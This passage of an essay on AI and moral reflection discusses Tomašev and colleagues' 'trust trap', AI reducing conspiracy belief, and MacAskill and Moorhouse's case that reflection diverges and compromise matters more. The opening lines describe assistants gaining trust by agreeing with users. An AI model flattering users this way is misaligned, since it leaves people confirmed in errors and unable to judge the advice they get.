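The user may not notice, because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and recommend assistants whose influence adapts as conditions change. AI can also help people correct their errors. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

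But the "best" values in this model are those that help people do well in their society. In 1924 a white Virginian would have got on better by accepting the ideal of racial purity than by opposing it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical claims and that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary. An assistant that helped its user fit in could do as much to preserve a bad ideal as one that never updated.

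### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in MacAskill's series, he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that advanced AI will help everyone reflect until they agree on what is good. They argue that much of today's moral agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want a world of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want would aim for something different.

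They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If reflection is a random walk, the average distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. This assumes that good reasons don't pull people in the same direction, an assumption Huemer would reject.

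MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might not converge on the same moral views even if there are moral truths, because those truths could seem alien and some people would prefer not to learn them. People may also choose AI advisers the way politicians choose human ones, to help them act on a worldview they already hold. Plecker, for example, would probably have asked an AI to search birth records for "near white" families rather than asking it whether racial purity mattered.

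They think compromise is a more likely route to a very good future. People with different values could trade, each giving up what they care about less. But trade protects only those who have something to bargain with or someone to speak for them. Chickens can't negotiate, and the essay warns that people might one day design digital minds that never complain about serving them.
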